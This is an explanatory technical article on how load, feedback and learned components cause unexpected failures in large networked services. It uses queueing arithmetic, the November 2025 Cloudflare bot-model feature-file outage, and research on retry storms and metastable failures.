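# Feedback and unpredictable behaviour in large networked machine-learning services

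## Background: how learned components, load and feedback interact

A large online service, such as a shop, a payment network or a chat assistant, consists of many programs that run on separate machines and call one another over a network. When a customer opens a shop's front page, the program that receives the request calls others to look up the account, fetch a list of products and work out prices, and those programs may make further calls before they return a result. Companies build services this way so that each team can change its own part without waiting for the others. However, the parts still depend on one another, so a part that becomes slower or returns slightly different results changes the conditions under which connected parts run. The whole service can then behave in ways that tests of the altered part did not show.

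Some of these programs are now learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. In the shop, a ranking model sorts the products, a fraud model scores the payment, and another model scores the traffic for signs of bots. Such models take as input a list of features, which are measured properties such as the age of an account or the number of payments in the last hour. In a chat assistant, the main component is a language model, and ordinary programs route requests and store conversations.

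Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018), in *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, followed seven machine-learning projects at companies of different sizes. One was a recommender for a media-streaming service, which grew from a small prototype into a full production system. Another was a fraud model for a gaming company that had previously relied on hand-written rules. Learned components also run in infrastructure that users never see. Cheng Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, lists models in real deployments that decide which items a data-centre cache admits, which items a content-delivery network discards, how servers allocate memory and where virtual machines run. He describes them as isolated successes that specialist teams built and maintain by hand. Speed is one obstacle to wider use, because a cache picks an item to discard in nanoseconds and even a small neural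 network often takes longer than the operation it is meant to improve. Coding agents have begun to write routines for these decisions instead, but they produce ordinary code that an engineer can read, not a learned component.

### Load

The simplest way for one program to affect another is to send it more work. Consider a server that can complete 100 requests a second on average. Requests arrive at random (formally, as a Poisson process) and need varying amounts of work (exponentially distributed). The mean time that a request spends at the server, waiting included, is then

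W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the capacity and λ the arrival rate. At 80 requests a second the mean time is 1/20 of a second, or 50 milliseconds. At 95 it is 200 milliseconds, and at 99 it is a full second. Between 80 and 99 the load rises by about a quarter and the delay rises twentyfold. At 100 or more the queue never settles and goes on growing for as long as the load lasts.

By Little's law, the long-run average number of requests in the system equals the average arrival rate times the mean time a request spends there. At 80 requests a second, the average is 80 × 0.05 s = 4 requests, and at 99 it is 99 × 1 s = 99. The law holds for almost any stable system, whatever the pattern of arrivals. Every waiting request occupies some memory and usually a network connection, so a server with room for only fifty requests at once will run out of space before it runs out of processing capacity.

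A non-linear response is an effect that is not proportional to its cause. *Falling off the cliff*, a 2005 operating systems workshop paper by Coady, Cox and colleagues, defines it for computer systems as the same change in input producing one behaviour at light load and a different one at heavy load. The change need not come from users. In one of the paper's examples, an administrator slightly enlarges a database's memory buffer, which causes the database to choose a different query plan, and throughput drops sharply.

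A learned component can push a service along this curve even if the number of users stays the same. Suppose a cache, which stores recent results, receives 1,000 requests a second. It passes the requests it cannot serve to a database that can handle 100 a second. If the cache serves 92 percent of requests, the database receives 80 a second and responds to each in 50 milliseconds. If a newly trained policy for discarding items lowers the cache's share to 90.1 percent, the database receives 99 a second and takes a full second to respond to each. A test of the cache alone would show that the share of requests it serves had fallen by less than two percentage points.

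Companies try to catch such effects with a staged rollout, releasing a change to a small share of machines or users first and then to more. The same arithmetic shows how this can fail. With the new policy on 1 percent of the traffic, the database receives about 80.2 requests a second and its mean time rises from 50 to 50.5 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. With the policy on half the traffic, the mean time is about 95 milliseconds, and most of the slowdown comes after that. An engineer could find the loss at the first stage by comparing the hit rates of the two groups, but would probably approve the next stage if watching only response times.

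### Feedback

The number of requests people send depends on how slow the service is, although the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Local telephone switches can carry far fewer simultaneous calls than they have subscribers. When an emergency causes a spike in calls, as Coady and colleagues describe, callers who don't get prompt service hang up and redial. Redialling adds load, so fewer calls succeed and more people redial. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects in which a part's output affects its own input, directly or through other parts. Telephone engineers weakened this loop by having switches serve the newest call first, instead of the oldest, during overload. A larger fraction of callers then get a prompt connection and have no reason to redial.

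Some feedback loops damp disturbances. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and halves its sending rate, which relieves the congested link. If the link loses packets for some other reason, the same rule slows the connection unnecessarily. So whether a loop helps depends on the conditions around it, which the designer of the rule may never have seen.

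Feedback loops that reinforce overload are the more dangerous kind. A computer running more programs than fit in its memory must keep moving data to and from disk. Past a certain point, it spends most of its time doing this rather than running the programs, which is called thrashing. Some overloads continue after the event that started them has ended. Engineers call these metastable failures, and *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) traces them to feedback between components that are each working correctly.

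### Emergent behaviour before machine learning

Thrashing and most of the other classic cases of emergent behaviour need no learned component. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that no single part shows when run alone. Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006) argued that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex, interconnected and widely spread, and called for research into its causes. Student reviews from a Brown University seminar (*11/3 Reviews*, a thread beginning with Gomez, 2009) list some of his examples. One is Ethernet capture, in which one computer on a shared cable keeps winning the right to transmit. Another is London's Millennium Footbridge, where slight sideways movement led pedestrians to adjust their steps, which made the bridge sway more.

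Unwanted synchronisation is another case. Routers, which direct traffic between networks, send each other updates at regular intervals. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson used simulation and analysis to show that the updates of many independent routers can become synchronised, though one would expect them to spread out evenly. In general, adding a single router turns a completely unsynchronised stream of messages into a completely synchronised one. Testing the added router on its own would not have revealed this, since it behaves exactly like the others.

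*War Stories*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter on surprises in protocol design, describes a tree-shaped network in which a broadcast, a message meant for every machine, travelled up to the root and was then sent down every branch. When someone disconnected a cable, its loose end reflected the broadcast back up the line. The next machine treated the reflection as a new broadcast and passed it to the root, which sent it down again. This loop repeated as fast as the network could carry the message. Reflection from a loose cable and broadcasting through the root are each harmless alone.

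Several readers have doubted that the word "emergent" adds anything. Gomez objected that software has an architect who can see the whole system, so failing to predict its behaviour is the same kind of failure as an ordinary bug. Rushby suspects that the word has "more glitter than substance" in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, slides from the research institute SRI International. He suggests calling a property emergent only until we learn to explain it. He also notes that Mogul's examples mostly involve lost performance and fairness, and seldom outright failure.

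The word is still useful for describing where testing would have been needed, although the doubters are right that every case above can be explained after the fact. As Rushby explains, engineers may verify that A and B together have one required property and that A and C together have another, yet find that C disrupts the interaction between A and B when all three run, even though each component passes its own tests. He notes that this is why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

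Most software has too many combinations of settings to test them all. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (Sage, 2003) gives the example of a program with ten settings and four possible values for each. Such a program has about a million configurations, and measuring them all at half an hour each would take almost sixty years. The commercial directory program that Sage studied had hundreds of settings.

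### Entanglement

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues, who all worked at Google, drew on their experience to describe how learned components add to these difficulties. They reported no measurements, so the paper is good evidence that such problems occur but little evidence of how often.

Their central idea is entanglement, a dependence between parts such that changing one alters what the others do. A model combines all its features, so if the values of one feature shift, the best use of every other feature may shift too. Changes to the training data or training settings can have the same effect. They summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". An improvement to one part can do as much harm as a fault. Suppose a fraud model uses another team's address-risk score, which runs too high for new buildings. The model will have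 learned to discount the score for those addresses. When the other team corrects the error, the fraud model still discounts the score and lets through payments it should stop.

Something similar happens when one model corrects another. For example, a model that predicts delivery times by car might always be five minutes too low. A second model has learned to predict bicycle times by adding twelve minutes to the first model's prediction, and five of those minutes make up for the first model's error. If the team fixes the first model, its car predictions become correct, but the second model's bicycle predictions become five minutes too long. Sculley and colleagues call such a chain a correction cascade. A long one can end in what they call an improvement deadlock, in which improving any single model makes the whole system worse.

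The team in the delivery example knows that the second model exists, but teams often don't know what else uses their model's output. The output may go into a log file, where engineers elsewhere in the company find it and use it in their own programs. Sculley and colleagues call such programs undeclared consumers. For example, a customer-support tool might read the fraud score and put customers who score above 0.7 at the back of the queue. If the fraud team retrains its model and typical scores rise, the team will adjust its own threshold, but nobody will adjust the one in the support tool, and honest customers will wait longer for no visible reason.

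Two systems can also influence each other with no data passing between them. In one example from the paper, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. Better product choices change what users click on. The reviews system trains on those clicks, so its next version behaves differently and changes the clicks again. This is a hidden feedback loop, and it can connect separate companies. An error in one investment firm's trading model can move prices, and a rival's model then reacts to them. *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, by Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, describes this more generally as a hidden channel, a flow of information through the shared environment that the sender is unaware of and the designers left out of their models. This kind of loop is harder to find than a direct one, in which a model influences its own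 future training data, because no single team can see all of it.

The costliest example in the 2015 paper was an ordinary software fault, not a learning problem. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Sculley and colleagues estimate that at least 95 percent of the code in a mature machine-learning system may be there to support the model, and this supporting code fails in familiar ways.

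### What a learned component adds

A hand-written fraud rule or cache policy can take part in any of these loops, but engineers can know less beforehand about a trained one. They use machine learning where they cannot express the desired behaviour as program logic, so they have no written specification to check the result against. They can check whether a sorting routine sorts correctly, but they can only score a ranking model on a set of examples, and as Arpteg and colleagues point out, nobody knows that score until the model has run on the data. Rushby's difficulty was that verified parts can fail together, and engineers often cannot verify a learned component even on its own.

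The score usually comes from training the model on some of the examples and measuring its accuracy on the rest. This assumes that the deployed model will meet the same mix of cases, but Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) warn in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* that it often does not. The problem is worse for components that manage load. Cheng Tan observes that extreme conditions are rare in any training set, and that training to reduce the average error will sacrifice performance in those conditions for a small gain in the common case. These conditions include the heaviest load, when the server in the queueing example is close to 99 requests a second and has the least spare capacity to absorb a bad decision. Learned rules also usually lack the known worst case that simple hand-written rules often have.

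Retraining then changes the behaviour again, sometimes without any code change for a reviewer to inspect. Suppose that a new version of a language model gives equally good but longer answers, which take 5 percent more time to produce. It would pass a test of answer quality. But on a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second, the capacity falls to about 95, and at a steady load of 90 requests a second the mean reply time rises from 100 to about 190 milliseconds.

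## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025: a database change reaches a bot-detection model

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that sit between websites and their visitors. The servers keep copies of pages close to visitors and filter out attacks. The company estimates that roughly 20 percent of websites use its services, according to Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025). On 18 November 2025, much of this network returned error pages for about three hours. Services including ChatGPT, Claude, X and Spotify went fully or partly offline, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

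The company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), published an unusually detailed account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, which includes the faulty query and the line of code that crashed. Most of what follows is based on it. Outside measurements in ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) agree with it on when the outage started and what kind of errors visitors saw.

### From a permission to a crash

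Cloudflare's bot-detection model estimates whether a person or an automated program sent a request. Its scores range from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a human), according to Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores*. Customers write rules that block or challenge visitors according to this score. The model used about 60 features at the time, listed in a configuration file. Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare rebuilt this feature file every five minutes and sent each new version to every machine in its network.

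The program that built the file got the list of features from a database cluster, a group of machines that share one large database. It queried the cluster for the names and types of all columns in a particular table. The cluster held the underlying data in a database called "r0" and presented it to users through another called "default". The query did not specify a database, which had been unnecessary because, until that day, a request for column names returned only those in "default".

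At 11:05 UTC engineers deployed a change to the cluster's permissions that also made the "r0" tables visible. They wanted each query to run under the account of the user who started it, instead of a shared system account, so that one user's bad query could not affect the others. The new column lists were more accurate, but the query that built the feature file now returned each column twice, once from "default" and once from "r0", so the file filled up with duplicates.

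The proxy, the program through which all customer traffic passes, reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the bad file had more. Doubling 60 gives only 120, which would have fitted. Prince writes that the rows more than doubled but does not explain the rest of the increase. The proxy's code for checking the limit correctly returned an error, but the code that called it did not handle errors and crashed. Visitors then saw a server error message.

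This response is extremely non-linear, since the list could have grown from 60 features to 200 without anyone noticing, but one more would have stopped the proxy. In *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about outages, treats the case as an example of saturation. He argues that every system has limits and that engineers discover some of them only by exceeding them. He prefers explicit limits, like this one, because they tend to produce clearer error messages.

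### Why it looked like an attack

Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so only some of its machines had the new permissions. Every five minutes the query ran on one part of the cluster, producing a bad file if that part had the update and a good one if it didn't. Each file then went out to the whole network. ThousandEyes describes a test that could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

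The gradual update gave little protection, because a staged rollout limits damage only if the later steps are staged too. If a quarter of the cluster had the new permissions and the query was equally likely to run anywhere, each new file would have had a one in four chance of being bad, and a bad file would have reached all of Cloudflare's machines.

The cycle of recovery and failure also made the cause harder to find. Internal faults don't usually repair themselves and return, but attacks often come in waves, and Cloudflare's engineers had recently dealt with a series of very large ones from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran entirely outside the company's own infrastructure, then went down too. Some of the team suspected that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page, but the two failures were a coincidence. Once every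 machine in the database cluster had the update, all new files were bad and the network stayed down.

The first visible symptom was also misleading. Workers KV, a storage service that many other Cloudflare products use, was returning errors because its requests passed through the proxy. The team spent the first hour and a half trying to repair Workers KV by redirecting traffic and restricting accounts.

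| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permissions change |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customer traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and Access, a login service for companies, bypass the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new files |
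| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last affected services are working again |

Cloudflare detected the problem in three minutes but took about two hours to diagnose it. Gergely thinks that a specific log message for the failed check, with an alert when such messages multiplied, would have saved an hour or two. The outage lasted just over three hours from the first errors to the main repair, although Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, reports that the company failed to deliver traffic for about two hours and ten minutes.

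### Two proxies, two kinds of failure

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. The bad file affected both. FL2 crashed and returned errors. FL kept running but could not compute bot scores properly and gave every request a score of zero.

In Cloudflare's documentation, a bot score of zero means that no score was computed. A shop that blocked every request scoring below 30 would also block those scoring zero, so during the outage it would have blocked all its human customers. Prince confirms that customers with rules to block bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, while those whose rules ignored the score noticed nothing. FL produced no errors, so a monitor that counted errors would have shown the affected sites as healthy.

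Overall, the old proxy did less harm, and the engineers' bypass at 13:05 worked by moving Workers KV and Access back to it. But its fallback, the simpler behaviour a system switches to when a component fails or is uncertain, was accidental. Nobody seems to have checked that the value the old proxy supplied was safe for the rules that would use it.

### Effects beyond the proxy

Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human, also depended on the failing systems, and Cloudflare used it on its dashboard's login page. Customers who were not already logged in could not reach the settings that might have let them work around the outage. Some customers changed their internet address records so that visitors went directly to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first of these changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X switched at around 13:40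 and became reachable again, but the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds because X's own servers were farther away.

The crashes also slowed requests that still succeeded. Cloudflare's debugging systems automatically attach extra information to unhandled errors, and doing this for so many errors used a lot of processor time. In the earlier queueing formula, this lowered the capacity μ of machines still serving traffic.

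Repairing the file then caused a new overload. Between 14:40 and 15:30, a backlog of logins and repeated attempts from people who had been unable to log in overwhelmed the dashboard. Engineers ended the overload by letting the system handle more logins at once. Retries can keep an overload going by themselves, but the main outage involved no such loop. Its effects ran in one direction, from the database to the file to the proxy, and the proxy recovered when engineers replaced the file and restarted the proxy.

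### Was this a machine-learning failure?

There is a good case that the outage was an ordinary software fault. Cloudflare's one-line summary attributes it to a bug in the logic that generated the feature file. The query lacked a filter and the proxy could not handle an oversized file, both familiar errors in hand-written code. The model had not learned anything wrong, and no retraining had changed its behaviour. On FL2, the proxy crashed before the model could use the new file. Both faults were in the supporting code that, according to Sculley and colleagues, makes up most of a machine-learning system.

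The model still mattered because it was the reason the file existed and was distributed so quickly. Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and could reverse a release automatically if it caused problems. It did not apply this procedure to the feature file, which it treated as configuration. Prince explains that the file had to be sent out often and quickly because attackers adapt. A model that needed new inputs only once a month could have received them through the staged process, which would probably have caught the bad file early.

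A hand-written list of hostile addresses would also need frequent updates, and an oversized list could crash a proxy in the same way. The learned component was a reason to distribute updates rapidly and globally, but the danger came from the decision to do so without checks.

Gergely thinks it would have been extremely hard to predict that the permissions change would take down part of the web, and knows of no good way to test such changes. That seems right for someone starting from the database, since the query's dependence on its column lists was undeclared and the permissions change did what its designers intended. The crash was easier to foresee from the proxy alone, where a test with a file of 201 features would have revealed it without any knowledge of the database. Hochstein warns against concluding that the programmer was careless, since nothing in the public account shows what that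 person knew. The limit was more than three times the number of features in use, so exceeding it may have seemed too unlikely to test.

### The remedies and the outage of 5 December

Prince promised four changes. Cloudflare would check configuration files it generated as strictly as user input, and add more global kill switches, which turn off a feature quickly everywhere. It would also prevent error reports from exhausting a machine's resources, and review how every module of the proxy behaved when something failed. Prince did not include staged rollout of configuration. The first change addresses the cause most directly, because a check on the number of features would have rejected the bad file.

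Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, the network failed again for 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. Cloudflare (2025) reported that its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. They were gradually increasing the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect when they found that an internal testing tool did not support the larger size. They turned the tool off using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

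They did this with a kill switch. It correctly skipped the rule that ran the test rules, but later code in the old proxy tried to read a result from the skipped rule and failed because there was none. Cloudflare had used the switch successfully before, though never on a rule of this type, and the error had been in the code for years. FL2 was unaffected this time. No learned component was involved, which supports the view that the decisive weakness in November was distributing changes globally without checks.

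The December outage also shows a drawback of kill switches, one of the November remedies. In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Hochstein defends them as valuable but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail. He also cautions against inferring that reliability has declined from two outages so close together. If twelve independent accidents fall at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is about 0.005 percent, so clusters are normal.

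On 19 December Cloudflare made staged rollout of configuration the most important part of its recovery plan. In the plan, Cloudflare also named two places where the November fault could have been contained. The code that read the feature file could have fallen back on a set of checked default values, though the bot model would have lost some recent fine-tuning. Failing that, the proxy could have let traffic through with an acceptable default score when the bot module crashed. That default would have to be chosen carefully, as the old proxy's scores of zero showed.

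Some of this work caused a third outage. On 20 February 2026 a new automated task, meant to replace a risky manual procedure, began to delete customers' internet address blocks. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task's request for blocks awaiting deletion left the value of that setting empty, so the server returned every block. The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it, and repair was complete about five hours after the first withdrawals. This too was an ordinary fault that did not involve a learned component. The outage would have been worse if the task had deleted all the blocks at once instead of in turn. Better recovery tools were already in development, and Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, regards this as unavoidable because a known risk remains until the work to remove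 it is finished.

Cloudflare declared the programme complete in *Code Orange* (2026), dated 1 May. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration in stages, watches for problems and reverses bad changes automatically. It can handle data files such as the bot model's feature list. If the proxy cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one or, if there is none, lets traffic through. Cloudflare says that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The company has also banned the coding shortcut behind the November crash, except in tests and build scripts, and AI code reviewers flag violations for people to check.

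These claims about the repairs come from Cloudflare itself. More than 200 employees took part in an emergency drill on 7 April, which tested access to tools during an outage. The report does not describe any trial in which engineers deliberately sent out an oversized feature file. It also does not give the time a new feature file now takes to reach the whole network, or the number of bots that get through in the meantime. In its December plan, Cloudflare had conceded that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

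## Retry storms: why an overloaded service can stay broken

Cloudflare's network recovered in November 2025 once engineers had replaced the faulty file, but some other services stay broken even after whatever overloaded them has gone. This is called a metastable failure. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) set out a framework for these failures in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or the loss of some machines, starts the failure, and a feedback loop called the sustaining effect keeps the service degraded afterwards. During the failure the machines are busy, but their goodput, the useful work they complete per unit of time, is very low.

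The most common sustaining effect is a retry storm. A client (any program that sends requests) usually resends a request if it gets no answer within a fixed time. This works well if the network lost the first message, but if the server is slow because it is overloaded, each retry adds to its load.

Bronson and colleagues call a service stable if its load is low enough that it recovers by itself from any temporary overload. They call it vulnerable if it handles its normal load well but an overload could cause a metastable failure. Companies deliberately run vulnerable services because they are cheaper. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service receiving 3,000 if a cache answers 90 percent of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

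Brooker (2021) recommended the paper to anyone who builds large systems, but thought it overstated its novelty because such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research. An old example is telephone callers redialing during an emergency.

### How common the failures are

For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They added one from Twitter, where some of the team worked, for a total of 22 cases from 11 organisations. In the preceding decade, metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider.

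Engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes, and unnoticed bugs together made up about 45 percent of the triggers in the public reports. Load spikes contributed to about 35 percent of incidents, and 45 percent of incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted more than three days.

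The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. Companies also tend to publish reports on their worst outages. The survey is therefore good evidence that metastable failures occur in many organisations and can be severe, but it cannot show what share of all failures they make up. None of the sustaining effects the researchers identified depended on a learned component.

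### Five requests to spare

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* includes a model of a retry storm that is small enough to follow by hand. In each time step, a server can handle 35 requests and clients normally send 30 new ones, which leaves capacity for 5 more. A client that hasn't received an answer resends its request every four steps until it gets one.

Twenty requests that have been waiting for a long time therefore produce 20 / 4 = 5 retries a step on average. Together with the 30 new requests, they take up the server's whole capacity and leave nothing for working off a backlog. In general, the number of overdue requests that uses up the spare capacity is

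P = (s − r) × T

where s is the server's capacity, r the normal load and T the number of steps between retries. Here it is (35 − 30) × 4 = 20.

With 40 overdue requests there are 10 retries a step, so 40 messages arrive and the server can handle only 35. Retries also waste some of that capacity, because the server takes messages in order of arrival and has always answered the original request by the time it reaches a retry. If a quarter of the queue is retries, only about 26 of the 35 messages handled in a step are original requests. Clients send 30 new requests in that time, so the number of unanswered requests rises by almost 4, which soon adds another retry to each step.

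The margin shrinks quickly as normal load approaches capacity. At a load of 34, four overdue requests would be enough. The model has no learned component, but a learned component could reduce the margin by running slightly slower. If a retrained version took 5 percent longer per request, the server's capacity would fall from 35 to about 33.3 and the threshold from 20 to about 13. A third of the spare capacity would be gone, but clients would notice nothing on a normal day.

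Whether the service recovers from a surge depends on how long the surge lasts. Suppose traffic rises from 30 to 50 requests a step for four steps. The queue grows by 15 a step and reaches 60, which the server can clear in less than two steps. Clients get their answers before they would retry. After the surge, the queue shrinks by 5 a step and is empty after twelve steps.

If the same surge lasted twelve steps, the queue would reach 180 even without retries. A new request would then wait more than five steps, so its client would resend it at least once. When traffic returned to normal, the 30 new requests in each step would bring at least 30 retries, six times the spare capacity, and the queue would keep growing. The researchers' simulations show the same contrast. Goodput rises briefly after the shorter kind of shock, because the server has more requests to answer, but it collapses and stays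 low after the longer kind.

Huang and colleagues found a similarly sharp boundary with real software. They ran the MongoDB database on three machines at about 6,200 requests a second. Clients retried up to four times if they got no answer within three seconds. As a trigger, the researchers temporarily cut the main machine's processor time. The database recovered from a ten-second cut of 78 percent but not from one of 80 percent. After the 80 percent cut, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell to about 600. Shortening the 80 percent cut to nine seconds let the database recover, and so did reducing the load by about 30 percent.

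They show only one run for each setting, so the exact boundary might shift in repeated runs. Even so, an engineer who had tested only the 78 percent cut would have concluded that the database could cope with such slowdowns.

### Components that destabilise one another

Huang and colleagues define metastable failure as an overload that outlasts its trigger because a feedback loop either adds load or reduces capacity. Retries add load. At Twitter, the loop reduced capacity through garbage collection, in which a program reclaims memory it no longer needs. A long queue took up memory, so the servers spent more time reclaiming memory and less time answering requests, which made the queue longer.

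This definition describes the symptoms well, but *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* offers an explanation of their cause. It measures how far each component is from its goal. The server's distance is the number of queued messages beyond the 35 it can clear in one step, and the clients' distance is the number of unanswered requests above 20. Each component acts to reduce its own distance, but its success depends on the other. The server catches up if fewer than 35 messages arrive in each step, and the clients catch up if they receive answers faster than they make new requests.

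After a long surge, neither condition holds. Clients retry to get answers, and their retries lengthen the server's queue. The server works through the queue, but many of its answers are to retries and don't help the clients still waiting. The researchers call a cycle like this a metastable fault. Each component stabilises itself when conditions are good but can push the next one away from its goal.

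Whether such a fault causes a failure depends on scheduling, which the researchers define as everything that determines the order and timing of events, including timers and queues. In the model, clients retry on a fixed timer and the server takes messages in order of arrival, and both choices favour the retries. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure requires a metastable fault. A designer could therefore rule out the failure by checking pairs of components and finding no cycle, and software could do much of this checking.

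One of their cases comes from a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called the cluster manager tried to keep a minimum number of servers active. Active servers regularly sent it a signal called a heartbeat. When a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one.

Some servers crashed, and the rest had to share their traffic. The remaining servers became so busy that they missed heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep too. Servers went to sleep quickly but woke slowly, which left too few active in the meantime. When the replacements woke, they were overloaded too and missed their own heartbeats. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

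The researchers present this as a metastable failure that people would miss under the older view, because it appeared as an oscillation rather than as high delay and low goodput. It is only a partial counterexample, since overload made the servers miss heartbeats. But comparing the platform's total load with its total capacity would not have revealed the problem, because idle machines were available and the manager kept switching active ones off too early.

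Their explanation also leads to a different remedy, in which the manager delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to wake. The delay must exceed the time a server takes to wake plus the time the manager waits for a missing heartbeat. The researchers prove that this works in a simplified model in which overload ends as soon as enough servers are active, but they report no trial on the platform itself.

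### Stopping a retry storm and preventing one

The usual response to a live retry storm is load shedding, or refusing some requests so that the server can handle the rest. Engineers used it in more than half of the incidents in the survey. Knowing how much to refuse is hard. In the 35-request model, 100 overdue requests produce 25 retries a step, so the queue begins to shrink only when new requests fall below 10. An operator who halved new requests from 30 to 15 would see the queue keep growing and might conclude that the cause was something else.

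At Twitter, the failure began during a planned test at peak load. Engineers cut the load in several rounds to more than 20 percent below a level the service had handled before the peak. The queue was still over 50 percent longer than it had been at that earlier level, and the share of successful requests kept falling. The service recovered only after a restart.

Restarting a server empties its queue and memory, which ends some loops that load shedding cannot. However, it throws away work in progress, and clients that are still waiting will send their requests again. A restart can also cause a failure if the machine holds a cache, because the cache comes back empty and the database behind it receives all the traffic. Adding capacity, as Cloudflare's engineers did for their backlog of logins, avoids these losses if spare machines are available.

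Limiting the number of retries makes a retry storm less likely. With unlimited retries, no level of load is certain to be safe. Two retries per request can at most triple the load, so Huang and colleagues calculate that a service with this limit will always recover if its normal load is below a third of its capacity. To meet that condition, the server in the model could normally receive only 11 requests a step instead of 30. Few companies would leave so much capacity unused.

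Exponential backoff lets clients keep trying but makes them wait longer after each attempt, usually twice as long. After three doublings, the four-step wait in the model becomes 32 steps, and 100 overdue requests produce about 3 retries a step instead of 25. This gives the server time to catch up. But a client whose message really was lost may wait much longer than necessary.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* instead recommends changing the server so that it keeps original requests and retries in separate queues and serves the originals first. In the model, the server could then answer all 30 new requests in each step and 5 from the backlog, and clients would stop retrying as their answers arrived. This avoids the delay that backoff causes, but the server must be able to recognise a retry. It must also serve the retries at some point, because in a network that loses messages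 a retry may be the only copy that arrives. In the researchers' design, it does so once it has answered enough originals.

Designers can sometimes remove the loop altogether. When a cache suddenly empties, the database behind it slows down, and its answers arrive after the web server has stopped waiting. The web server discards these late answers, so the cache stays empty. Huang and colleagues reproduced this failure and found that a service could survive a larger loss of cached data if it waited two seconds instead of one. Under a more recent proposal, the web server would choose a few requests at random and wait for them however long they take. Their answers would always reach the cache and gradually refill it.

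### Predicting which settings are vulnerable

The MongoDB experiment shows why testing alone is a poor way to find these failures. Engineers would have to try many combinations of load, time limits, queue sizes and triggers, and each test of a real service can take hours. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching with fast models and checking the results with more realistic ones. The paper's mathematical model gives answers in seconds and its simulator in minutes. An emulator, which runs on real cloud machines but pauses instead of doing any work, takes hours, and stress tests of the actual service come last.

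Their example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for a response before retrying, up to five times. The mathematical model predicted that the server would probably not recover from a surge if its queue could hold 150 requests, but would recover if the queue could hold only 35. The simulator confirmed both predictions, using a surge of 15 requests a second that lasted ten minutes. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, which is within the clients' five-second limit. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so each request that joins the back has timed out by the time the server reaches it. An engineer might choose the larger queue to avoid turning requests away, but that would make the service less likely to recover from a surge.

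The emulator also got stuck when it used the larger queue, but retries made up a 20 percent larger share of requests than in the simulator, and the researchers had not yet found out why. They say the models have little practical value to operators until stress tests confirm them, but they present no results from such tests.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) develops the mathematical model further. The model tracks two numbers, the requests at the server and the requests waiting to be retried, and assigns a rate to each way they can change. A service is metastable if it has two conditions, such as a nearly empty queue and a full one, and takes far longer to move between them than to fall into one of them from anywhere else. The simple queue in the background section, which has no retries, cannot be metastable because it always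 drains when the load is below capacity and always grows when the load is above it.

In this model, a broken service will eventually get a run of quiet moments that lets it recover, but this can take a very long time. In an example with two connected servers, based on an industrial service, the model took about ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour.

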